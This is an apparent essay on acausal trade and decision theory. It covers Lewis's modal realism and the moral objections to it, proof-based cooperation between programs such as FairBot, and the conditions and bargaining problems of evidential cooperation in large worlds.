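Who exists sometimes depends on what people would choose. Nesov, commenting on *Can you control the past?*, imagines a grandfather who decides to have children only if his grandchildren would leave the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. But any grandchild who faces the boxes already knows she was born, just as the chooser with transparent boxes already sees the million. Only an updateless agent treats her own existence as still depending on the choice.

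### Lewis's possible worlds

The trade between painters and musicians would no longer be one-sided if both outcomes of the toss existed. In *On the Plurality of Worlds*, the philosopher David Lewis (1986) defends a view that implies they do. This view, modal realism, holds that every way a world could be is the way some world is. The claim that the worlds leave out no possibility is called plenitude. According to Lewis, the other worlds are as real as this one and contain ordinary, solid people and planets.

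On this view, "actual" works like "here". People in every world correctly call their own world the actual one, and no world is special. Calling something possible means saying that it happens in some world. Each person lives in only one world but has counterparts in others, who are people that closely resemble her. She could have become a doctor if one of her counterparts did.

Lewis argued for possible worlds from their usefulness, not from observation. As Bricker (2014) explains the argument, possible worlds let philosophers define many notions in terms of a few basic ones, much as sets do for mathematicians, and this is a reason, though not a decisive one, to believe in them. Adams thought this usefulness didn't justify believing in them. He wrote that we normally believe Henry Kissinger is more real than the Wizard of Oz, and not merely related to us in a different way.

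Lewis's worlds are isolated by definition. A world consists of everything that is some distance in space or time from everything else in it. A galaxy beyond the event horizon therefore belongs to this world, because it is a certain number of light-years away. Everett branches also count as connected in time, because they share a past. Things in Lewis's other worlds have no spatial or temporal relation to anything here, and they cannot cause anything here. Faster travel or a quantum computer might weaken the other kinds of isolation, but no discovery could weaken this one, because any place that sent a message here would turn out to be part of this world.

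Plenitude also affects correlation, because the worlds taken together contain every combination of choices by an agent and her twin. Lewis denied necessary connections between distinct things, so duplicates of any things can exist together in any combination. If an agent sends the million to her twin, there are worlds where the twin sends it too and others where the twin takes the $1,000, including worlds whose laws make the twin's machine malfunction.

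### When everything is settled in advance

Modal realism seems to make morality pointless. Adams asked what is wrong with making evils actual, "since they will occur in some other possible world anyway". Whether someone rescues a drowning child or walks past, a counterpart in another world does the opposite, so the total good across all worlds is the same.

Pruss (2021) extends the objection to quantum multiverses. He argues that reality as a whole is the same whatever anyone does, and that preventing an evil only changes which branch the person inhabits. He concludes that the part of ethics concerned with consequences disappears and only rules about an agent's own conduct could survive. If he is right, acausal trade disappears too, because the parties cannot bring about any more of what they want.

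The objection is that the contents of the multiverse are determined in advance and that they include every possibility in fixed amounts. These two claims need different answers.

Determinism alone does not remove an agent's reason to act. Suppose that 1,000 copies of one program, on separate planets, each stand beside a drowning child. The laws of nature determine in advance whether 1,000 children live or none do, by determining what the program does. If one copy reasons that the total is already settled and so it needn't bother, every copy reasons the same way and all the children drown. Compatibilists give the same answer to the worry that determinism makes deliberation pointless.

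The total number of survivors can be fixed without the agent knowing it. Before the program reaches its decision, an evidential agent running it expects 1,000 survivors if it rescues the child and none if it doesn't, so its options have very different values. They would have the same value only if the agent already knew the total, as in the case of the seer who announces what a twin will do.

Nesov's comment on *Can you control the past?* suggests a way to describe this without any influence between universes. He treats the agent as the algorithm, and the people or machines as the places where it runs. The algorithm's output determines what happens on all 1,000 planets without the copy on one planet affecting the others, so choosing that output helps to determine which multiverse there is.

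The same answer covers most decisions in an Everett multiverse. Suppose someone's reasons would lead her to rescue a child in 99.9% of the branch weight, while a more callous person would do so in 5%. The equations fix both figures, but the figures depend on how each person decides. Pruss's description fits someone who decides by flipping a quantum coin, which few people do when a child needs saving. Such a person rescues the child in half the branch weight whatever happens, and learns from her action only which half she is in.

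### Isolation or plenitude?

The objection from plenitude is harder to answer. If every possibility exists in fixed amounts, there is only one possible total, so no choice is evidence for a higher one. *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can* (Cresswell 2005) quotes Lewis as saying that it is futile to want the whole system of worlds to be different, because it couldn't have been.

Functional decision theory does not easily avoid this problem. A program's output does determine something about the worlds, because no possible world contains a correctly running copy of the program that gives the wrong output. But every physical arrangement still exists in some world, including some in which a very similar program does the opposite. If the output had been different, the worlds would contain the same rescues and drownings, and only the description of who was running which program would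 change.

Mark Heller's *The immorality of modal realism* (2003) has a thought experiment that helps show whether isolation is the cause. In Cresswell's retelling, Roz on Earth is the only person who can save a drowning child called Righty, while Lisa, on a distant planet, is the only person who can save Lefty. The women start in the same state of mind, and each one's choice begins with the spin of an electron in her brain. The electrons are paired so that they always take opposite spins, so exactly one of the women will rescue a child. Heller thinks that Roz may then have no clear obligation to save Righty, and that modal realism puts everyone in her position.

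Roz and Lisa live in the same universe, so the isolation of worlds isn't what weakens Roz's reason. We can see this by changing the link between the electrons while keeping the planets the same distance apart.

| Link between the two choices | Children saved, on average, if Roz acts | Children saved, on average, if Roz walks away |
|---|---|---|
| Always opposite | 1 | 1 |
| None, and Lisa acts half the time | 1.5 | 0.5 |
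| Always the same | 2 | 0 |

If Roz's choice has no link to the choice made in the other world, she has the usual reason to save one child. If the two choices always match, an evidential agent has twice as much reason to do so. Her reason disappears only if saving the child guarantees that a child drowns in the other world. Plenitude, the existence of every possibility, appears to guarantee this, and would do so even if the worlds could communicate.

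In this case, causal decision theory is more encouraging than its rivals. Hill (2022) argues in *Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem* that a person in Lewis's multiverse is in much the same position as someone facing Newcomb's predictor. Her choice is evidence about what her counterpart does but doesn't affect it.

| | Counterpart saves a child | Counterpart lets a child die |
|---|---|---|
| She saves a child | Two saved | One saved |
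| She lets a child die | One saved | None saved |

In either column, saving the child leaves one more child alive. A causalist such as Lewis should therefore say that her act makes a difference, even though she knows that she and her counterpart will act in opposite ways. Hill, who takes no side on Newcomb's problem, thinks Lewis overlooked a reply that followed from Lewis's own views. To make this reply, Hill has to say what would have happened in the other worlds if she had acted differently. That requires comparing impossible worlds, because no possible world contains all the others.

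The table also understates the problem by giving her a single counterpart. If infinitely many counterparts save a child and infinitely many don't, one more rescue doesn't make the total any larger. MacAskill and colleagues dealt with infinite universes by comparing ever larger regions around the agent. Those regions never include Lewis's other worlds, which aren't at any distance from her.

### Caring about one's own world

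Lewis replied that the objection troubles only very pure utilitarians, who care about the total good regardless of where it occurs or who enjoys it. Most wants aren't like that. In Cresswell's example, someone who hopes to win a lottery knows that somebody else will win if she doesn't, but she wants to win it herself. Similarly, according to Lewis, a decent person wants not to be someone who lets a child drown. As he put it, evils in other worlds "aren't your evils". The website ePhilosopher takes him to mean that people care about their conduct only so far as it causes good or harm.

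Cresswell finds this convincing for lotteries but strange for morality. Some people say about poverty abroad that we are responsible only for our own, but that is a moral opinion which others reject. He thinks Lewis could have given a better answer, which is that modal realism is meant to explain what "possible" means. If it succeeds, "my counterpart will save the child" means no more than "I might have saved the child", and it is wrong not to save the child precisely because I might have done so. The objection does apply to a different theory, on which this world has disconnected parts where everything happens. Whether that theory is true would be an ordinary question of fact, and Cresswell agrees that it might change people's obligations.

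Each of these replies preserves ordinary morality but removes the reason to trade between worlds. If Cresswell is right, the painters in another world are only painters who might have existed in this one, so the musicians have no more reason to make murals than before. If Lewis is right that people care mainly about their own world, the musicians gain nothing when painters elsewhere build a concert hall, even if they are certain it exists. And musicians who care about every world equally already know that all possible concert halls exist, and that no agreement could increase the number of halls.

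A trade between worlds would make sense to agents who care more widely than Lewis did, but not equally about every world. For instance, they might give more weight to worlds with simple laws, where a program usually does what it is written to do. The rescues and concert halls in those worlds would depend on what such programs decide, so the weighted total would no longer be fixed. In an Everett multiverse, physics supplies weights of roughly this kind. Lewis's worlds have none, so agents on both sides would have to choose their own, and the musicians would have to guess the painters' weights.

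## What prevents acausal trade between isolated agents

An agent that rejects causal decision theory is willing to trade with someone it can never affect, but it still needs a trading partner. Suppose two civilisations live beyond each other's event horizon. One wants gardens to exist and the other wants archives to exist, wherever they are. Each can give up one unit of what it wants to make something worth 100 units to the other. Both would be far better off if both did so, but having the right decision theory isn't enough to make this happen.

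### Five conditions

| What the gardeners need | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Reason to believe that the archivists exist | They expect nothing in return |
| Some idea of what the archivists want | They build things that the archivists don't value |
| Dependence between the two choices | The archivists do the same whatever the gardeners do |
| A way to make archives where they live | They have nothing to offer |
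| Archivists who care about archives everywhere | The archivists gain nothing from a distant archive |

The archivists need the same five things from their side, and a failure on either side harms both. If the gardeners can't work out what the archivists want, they can't set out to provide it. Archivists who understand this expect nothing useful from the gardeners, so they have no reason to build gardens, and the gardeners lose too.

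None of the conditions requires certainty, but doubts about them multiply. For the gardeners,

expected gain = P(archivists exist) × P(they know what gardeners want) × (p − q) × benefit − cost

where p − q is how much likelier the archivists are to help if the gardeners help. Suppose that the archivists have a 50% chance of existing and, if they exist, a 40% chance of guessing right about gardens, and that p − q is 0.1. The expected benefit is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 100 = 2, against a cost of 1. If the chance that they exist falls to 20%, the benefit falls to 0.8 and the gardeners should keep their resources.

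It is hard to learn a partner's goals by pure thought. For every imagined civilisation that would reward people for building archives, someone can imagine another that would reward burning them. Pascal's wager has the same problem with rival gods. If an agent has no reason to think that one kind of partner is more common than the other, their wishes cancel out. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) argues that people can get at least weak evidence about the values of distant agents, mainly by studying how biological and cultural evolution shape values. For instance, if most evolved creatures dislike pain, an agent could reduce pain without knowing anything about a particular partner.

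Oesterheld's preconditions also include consequentialism, which means caring about outcomes rather than one's own conduct. Someone who cares only about keeping her own promises gains nothing when a distant stranger keeps his.

The receiver must also value the help more than the giver values what it gives up. Diminishing returns can ensure this, as in the trade between quantum branches. Differences between universes can also ensure it, if one is much better suited to archives and the other to gardens.

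Isolated agents can never find out whether their partner kept its side of a trade, but that alone doesn't prevent one. People give to charities whose work they never see, and they can do so because that work depends causally on their gifts. Isolated agents need some other link between their actions and their partner's. Writers on the subject have proposed three: similarity, simulation and proof.

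### Thinking alike

The twins' choices are correlated because the twins are similar, but the choices of less similar agents are correlated only through the considerations that both act on. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who would like everyone except himself to cooperate. He can't bring this about by adopting the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", because a player called Dana who reasons as he does will exempt herself instead. Likewise, an agent who helps others because of an argument about correlated choices learns nothing about the behavior of agents who have never heard the argument or who dismiss it.

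Similar reasoning can also produce acts that look different. If Anna hurts her right arm and bandages it with her left hand, an onlooker will expect Bob, who has hurt his left arm, to use his right hand. People make such inferences easily because they understand the reason for the act. But Oesterheld doubts that any simple general rule describes how the decisions of different agents in different situations correlate. The gardeners and archivists may have no similarity as obvious as Anna and Bob's.

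### Simulating a partner

An agent that can run its partner's program can see what the partner does and respond, so it doesn't have to rely on resemblance. However, if two programs both follow the rule "simulate the other and copy its answer", each simulation contains another simulation, and neither program ever produces an answer.

The regress stops if each program has a small chance, say 1%, each time it runs, of cooperating without simulating its opponent. The chain of simulations then ends after about 100 levels on average. The last program cooperates, and all the others copy it. But the program also cooperates 1% of the time with opponents that always defect.

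A hundred nested simulations of a civilisation would take a lot of compute, unlike those of a simple program. Even one simulation may be infeasible, because two agents with equal memory generally can't each hold a complete model of the other as well as their own program.

If only the gardeners can run simulations, the archivists need another way to make their choice depend on what the gardeners choose. Otherwise the gardeners are like the chooser who simulates Newcomb's predictor. Once they know what the archivists will do, they have no reason to build archives.

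### FairBot

Proofs can replace simulations. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studies a prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

One simple program, IsMeBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so two versions defect against each other even if they differ only by a comment or the programming language. FairBot instead searches every proof up to a fixed length for one that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects.

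| Opponent | What FairBot can prove | FairBot's move | Opponent's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | The opponent cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Always defects | Nothing that helps | Defects | Defects |
| IsMeBot | Nothing that helps | Defects | Defects |
| Another FairBot | The opponent cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |

In the last row, the two FairBots cooperate, which is surprising. Each seems to be waiting for proof that the other will cooperate, so one would expect both to find no proof and defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about this case, and none of them gave a correct answer with a valid argument at first.

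The explanation is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Let P be the claim that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. Leaving aside the lengths of the proofs, the argument runs as follows:

1. If P has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. Anyone can prove this conditional by reading FairBot's code.
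2. Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves. Use it to build a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S has a proof, then P is true".
3. Suppose S has a proof. Then the system can also prove that S has a proof. Together with S, this gives a proof of P, so by step 1, P is true.
4. Step 3 has shown that if S has a proof, P is true. This is equivalent to S, so S now has a proof.
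5. By step 3 again, P is true.

Real programs can't search forever, so most of Critch's paper shows that the necessary proofs fit within FairBot's limit if the limit is large enough. The result also covers programs with quite different code, as long as each is "fair", meaning that it cooperates if it finds a proof within the length limit that its opponent will cooperate.

This shows that mutual prediction need not lead to an endless regress. It applies less well to the gardeners and archivists, whose decisions may not follow from any program short enough to reason about. The game also specifies which move counts as cooperation, which civilisations in different universes would first have to work out.

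### Where the source code comes from

Critch imagines two FairBots on separate computers that print their answers at the same moment. Neither printout affects the other, so a causal decision theorist would say that each would do better to print "defect". But no program can defect while FairBot cooperates with it, because FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate. According to Critch, each program benefits through a causal path that comes before its decision, in which the opponent reads its source code and predicts what it will do.

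The programs are therefore isolated only while they decide. Each had already received a copy of the other, and a programmer who had written different code would have changed how the opponent behaved. Even a causal decision theorist would submit a FairBot if she knew that the opponent was a FairBot and would read her program.

Permanently isolated agents might still have each other's code, for example if they were settlers who exchanged copies of their programs before losing contact. In other cases, only one side might have the other's code. Astronomers might pick up the program of a civilisation that can no longer receive anything from Earth. People on Earth could then prove things about the aliens, but the aliens would have no human program to study.

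Without any such causal link, an agent can still write down programs and reason about them, just as it can reason about numbers. But there are about 10^301 strings of 1,000 bits, and studying a string doesn't show whether anyone is running it. To know that a program belongs to a real partner, the agent needs evidence from contact, a shared past, or a theory about which minds the universe contains. It could reason about a broad class of minds instead of a single program, but it would then be relying on similarity again.

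### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) relies on similarity between agents, and large numbers of agents can make up for weak similarity. It needs no simulations or source code. Oesterheld, who proposed it under the name "multiverse-wide superrationality", starts from a version of Hofstadter's letter. Twenty people learn that they were chosen because they think alike. Each can either give $2 to every other player or take $5. If everyone gives, each gets $38, and if everyone takes, each gets $5. For an evidential decision theorist, giving is worthwhile if it makes each of the other 19 more than about 13 percentage points more likely to give, since 19 × $2 × 0.13 is about $5.

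In a large universe, acausal trade would be between civilisations that want different things. Oesterheld imagines someone who wants only to reduce suffering and lives where little suffering is left. She can reduce it further, which is worth 1 unit to her, or create a happy and artistic society worth 100 units to agents elsewhere. Someone who values art may live in a world full of both art and suffering, and can do more for others by reducing suffering than for themselves by adding art. If the two reason alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other helps too.

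With many possible partners, the condition for helping is

Σ (change in the probability that agent i helps × benefit from i) > cost

Suppose that there are a million agents, that each one's help is worth 0.01, and that helping costs 1.

| Rise in each agent's probability of helping | Expected benefit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | Help |
| 0.0001 | 1 | Break even |
| 0.00005 | 0.5 | Don't help |

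The argument holds even if most of the universe's inhabitants ignore it. Oesterheld supposes that the choices of 99.99% of agents are unconnected with ours. If a billion others remain and our helping raises each one's chance of helping by one percentage point, we can expect 10 million more helpers.

Oesterheld argues that this isn't a gamble on a tiny chance of an enormous prize, because if the agents decide more or less independently, a small increase in each one's probability of helping makes extra help almost certain. Similarly, if each of a million balls has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, some will almost certainly be blue.

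The reply works if each agent's probability really shifts by 0.001. But that figure may reflect uncertainty about a single question that concerns all of them. An agent might think there is a 1% chance that her choice shifts everyone's probability by 0.1, and a 99% chance that it shifts nobody's. The average shift is still 0.001 and the expected benefit is still 10, but she has a 99% chance of getting nothing.

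Agents who tend to do the opposite of what she does would reduce the sum. Oesterheld thinks such agents can't be typical. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C do the same thing. In a large population, the average correlation between pairs can therefore be strongly positive but only very slightly negative.

### Helping someone who can't help in return

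Drescher's point that people don't have to be helped by the same person they help also applies to ECL. Suppose A can make only what B wants, B only what C wants, and C only what A wants. Each can give up 1 unit to provide 3 units to the one that wants what it makes. No two of them can trade, but if all three help, each gains 2. If A refuses because B can't help it in return, this is evidence that C will refuse to help A for the same reason.

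The argument is weaker if the agents form a line instead of a ring, so that A can help B and B can help C, but nobody can help A. An evidential agent that knows it is first in the line has no reason to help. B can work this out, so it expects nothing from A and has no reason to help C. An updateless agent might still help, because it would choose a policy as if it didn't yet know its place in the line.

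Oesterheld finds that an agent should give its own values no priority when all agents are in the same position and choose alike. Suppose each agent can either produce 5 units for itself or give 2 units to each of 3 partners picked at random. If all agents give, each can expect to receive 3 × 2 = 6 units, so each should give.

### Agents who share one's own goals

The threshold calculation leaves out a loss. There are probably other agents who share the helper's values, and her choice is evidence about their choices too. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, besides the million potential partners, and that her helping raises by 0.002 the probability that each will help strangers instead of pursuing those values. If each one who does so sets those values back by 1 unit, she should expect to lose another 20 units. The total expected loss is then 21 units, more than twice the expected benefit of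 10.

Treutlein builds this cost into a model of ECL. Every agent has a type, which consists of its values and circumstances. The model assumes that the value of what happens in different places simply adds up. This fits someone who wants as much happiness as possible, but not someone who wants the average person to be happy. It also assumes that agents of the same type act alike, and that all agents would have the same beliefs if they didn't know their own type. When there are many agents, what one of them does at home hardly matters to it. A compromise benefits an agent if

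Σ (belief in another type × gain from that type's help) > belief in own type × loss when own type helps others

where the belief in a type is the probability that some other agent belongs to it.

Finnveden, in *Asymmetric ECL*, asks when two unequal groups can trade. Alice wants paperclips and lives where a paperclip costs $6 and a staple $1. Bob wants staples and lives where both cost $6. For the price of one paperclip, Alice could make six staples for Bob, while Bob has to give up one staple for each paperclip he makes for Alice. If they are the only two agents, and can adjust how much one of them gives, a deal that suits both exists when

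(A's influence on B × B's influence on A) × (A's gain ÷ B's loss) × (B's gain ÷ A's loss) > 1

Influence here means how much more likely an agent thinks the other is to keep the deal if it keeps the deal itself. If both agents put this at 0.1, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 × 6 = 0.06, so they can't trade.

Now suppose that the universe contains vast numbers of agents like Alice and vast numbers like Bob. The main cost to Alice is then that others who want paperclips make staples too. Finnveden therefore divides the result by each group's influence on its own members. If that is 0.2 for both groups, the result becomes

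0.06 ÷ (0.2 × 0.2) = 1.5

and a trade is possible. Making all the influences ten times weaker would change nothing, because only their ratio matters. The sizes of the two groups don't matter either, since a lopsided deal can make up for unequal numbers, as long as everyone agrees what the numbers are.

Correlations that are much weaker between groups than within them are therefore a serious obstacle. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He therefore doubts that ECL should guide the actions of humans or early AI systems, and thinks the same probably applies to far more advanced ones. If each group had 100 times more influence on its own members than on the other group, the product of the two gain-to-loss ratios would have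 to exceed 10,000 for both to benefit. The gardeners and archivists, who can each produce 100 units for every unit they give up, would break even.

Oesterheld answers a similar objection by arguing that a decision-making method is compatible with almost any goals. Two evidential decision theorists can reason identically about whether to cooperate even if one wants paperclips and the other staples. This shows that agents with different values can make correlated decisions, but not how strong the correlation is between real agents, who also differ in their evidence, their habits of thought and the arguments they have come across. A human who spends an afternoon thinking about ECL may reason about it very differently from a civilisation that has studied it for a million years.

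Supporters can also argue that the gains might be large enough to make up for weak correlations, because universes with different physical laws might differ enormously in what they are suited to produce. But the less a universe resembles ours, the less reason we have to expect its inhabitants to think as we do. Nobody has measured any of these quantities. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that did some of the work on ECL, no longer lists ECL among its research priorities, according to its *Overview*.

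### Rare partners

Uncertainty about whether partners exist also reduces how much each agent offers. Armstrong's 2017 series *Acausal Trade* models the agents as occupants of separate rooms, each of whom exists with some probability. If fewer partners are likely to exist, an agent expects less in return and contributes less. Trade shrinks both because there are fewer contributors and because each gives less, which Armstrong calls a "double decrease".

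Treutlein finds that the size of this effect depends on how quickly returns diminish. The table applies his model to two types of agent with a million units of resources each. In one case, spending x units on a goal is worth √x, and in the other it is worth log(1 + x), which levels off much faster.

| Chance that another agent is of the other type | Share spent on the other type's goals (√x) | Gain from trade (√x) | Gain from trade (log) |
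|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 90% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% | 28% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 8.5% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.6% |

With square-root returns, trade has almost disappeared when each type thinks the other makes up only 10% of the population. Rare partners remain worth helping under logarithmic returns because even a small gift is worth so much to the receiver.

Agents with unusual values gain the least from acausal trade. If only one civilisation in a trillion wants gardens, few others will think of gardens, and those that do will spend almost nothing on them. Civilisations that want gardens then have little reason to contribute to anyone else's goals. Some agents may have the right values but reason in a way that rules out acausal trade, perhaps because their makers designed them to refuse it. This further reduces the number of partners, and so how much the rest are willing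 to give. Armstrong thinks that an absurdly large number of potential partners might make up for all this.

### Agreeing on terms

Even agents who are sure that they want to cooperate may not know what cooperation requires. The prisoner's dilemma has only one way to cooperate, but Oesterheld gives an example with many. Three people can send one another cake but can't communicate. Player 1 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, player 2 likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and player 3 likes them equally. Player 1 has one cake of each flavour, player 2 has three vanilla cakes, and player 3 has one strawberry cake.

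Everyone gains if player 2 sends one vanilla cake to player 1 and two to player 3, while player 3 sends the strawberry cake to player 2. Everyone also gains if, in addition, player 1 sends player 2 a strawberry cake. Counting a cake of the less-liked flavour as 1 unit, and any cake as 1 unit for player 3, the results are:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange | 3 | 3 | 1 |
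| Player 1 keeps the strawberry cake | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Player 1 sends the strawberry cake | 4 | 8 | 2 |

Player 1 prefers the second row and player 2 the third, and dividing the cakes would create infinitely many other possibilities. Reasoning similarly doesn't tell the players which possibility to choose, because they are in different positions and can't tell which of their acts correspond.

Oesterheld recommends that all cooperators maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values. Treutlein proves that they must do this to reach an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. They still have to choose the weights. One proposal is to use a statistical rule to put all the values on a common scale, but Treutlein objects that this can leave some agents worse off than if they hadn't cooperated.

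He suggests that the Nash bargaining solution might stand out enough for isolated agents to settle on it separately. It picks the outcome with the largest product of the players' gains. Of the two cake exchanges, it favours the one in which player 1 sends the strawberry cake, because 1 × 5 × 1 = 5 is more than 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. To use the rule, the agents must also agree on what each would get without a deal, which is hard to define when there are no negotiations to break down.

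Dependence between agents' choices also doesn't determine a single set of terms for a trade. Treutlein uses Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium, in which each agent's act is the best one for it, given what the act indicates about the others. He proves that any outcome can be such an equilibrium if it leaves some agents better off, and none worse off, than when each simply pursues its own goals. Agents who settle on different equilibria could each make sacrifices to cooperate without receiving the benefit they expected.

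Finnveden tries to avoid the problem by having agents make a more abstract choice. Each asks whether to follow a procedure that looks for a fair joint policy and then carries out its own part. Suppose that Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, that Bob can send Alice any sum, and that following the procedure makes each 50 percentage points likelier to think the other will follow it. If Bob sends $2.33, both expect to gain about 17 cents:

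Alice: 0.5 × $2.33 − $1 ≈ $0.17

Bob: 0.5 × $5 − $2.33 = $0.17

The agents need to have thought of the same procedure and to have similar beliefs about how strongly their choices are linked, but their acts no longer need to match.

Finnveden also describes a case in which the procedure fails, with three players, here called Ira, Jo and Kit. Ira can press a button that costs Ira and Kit $1 each and gives Jo $3, and Jo can press one that costs Jo and Kit $1 each and gives Ira $3. Kit's button costs Kit $1 and gives the other two $1 each. If only Ira and Jo press their buttons, they gain $2 each and Kit loses $2. If all three press, Ira and Jo gain $3 each and Kit loses $3. The total gain is then only $3, so no transfer of money could leave Ira and Jo with at least $2 each and Kit with no loss. Ira and Jo would do better to cooperate without Kit, who would prefer that nobody cooperated.

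Treutlein shows that trades between isolated agents can break down in the same way. Whether a stable compromise exists depends on how a breakaway group expects the others to respond. One always exists if the group must prepare for the worst the others could do while efficiently pursuing their own goals. If the group expects the others to go back to pursuing their own goals separately, there may be no stable compromise. Isolated agents would have to guess which groups might break away and which response to expect, without hearing from each other.
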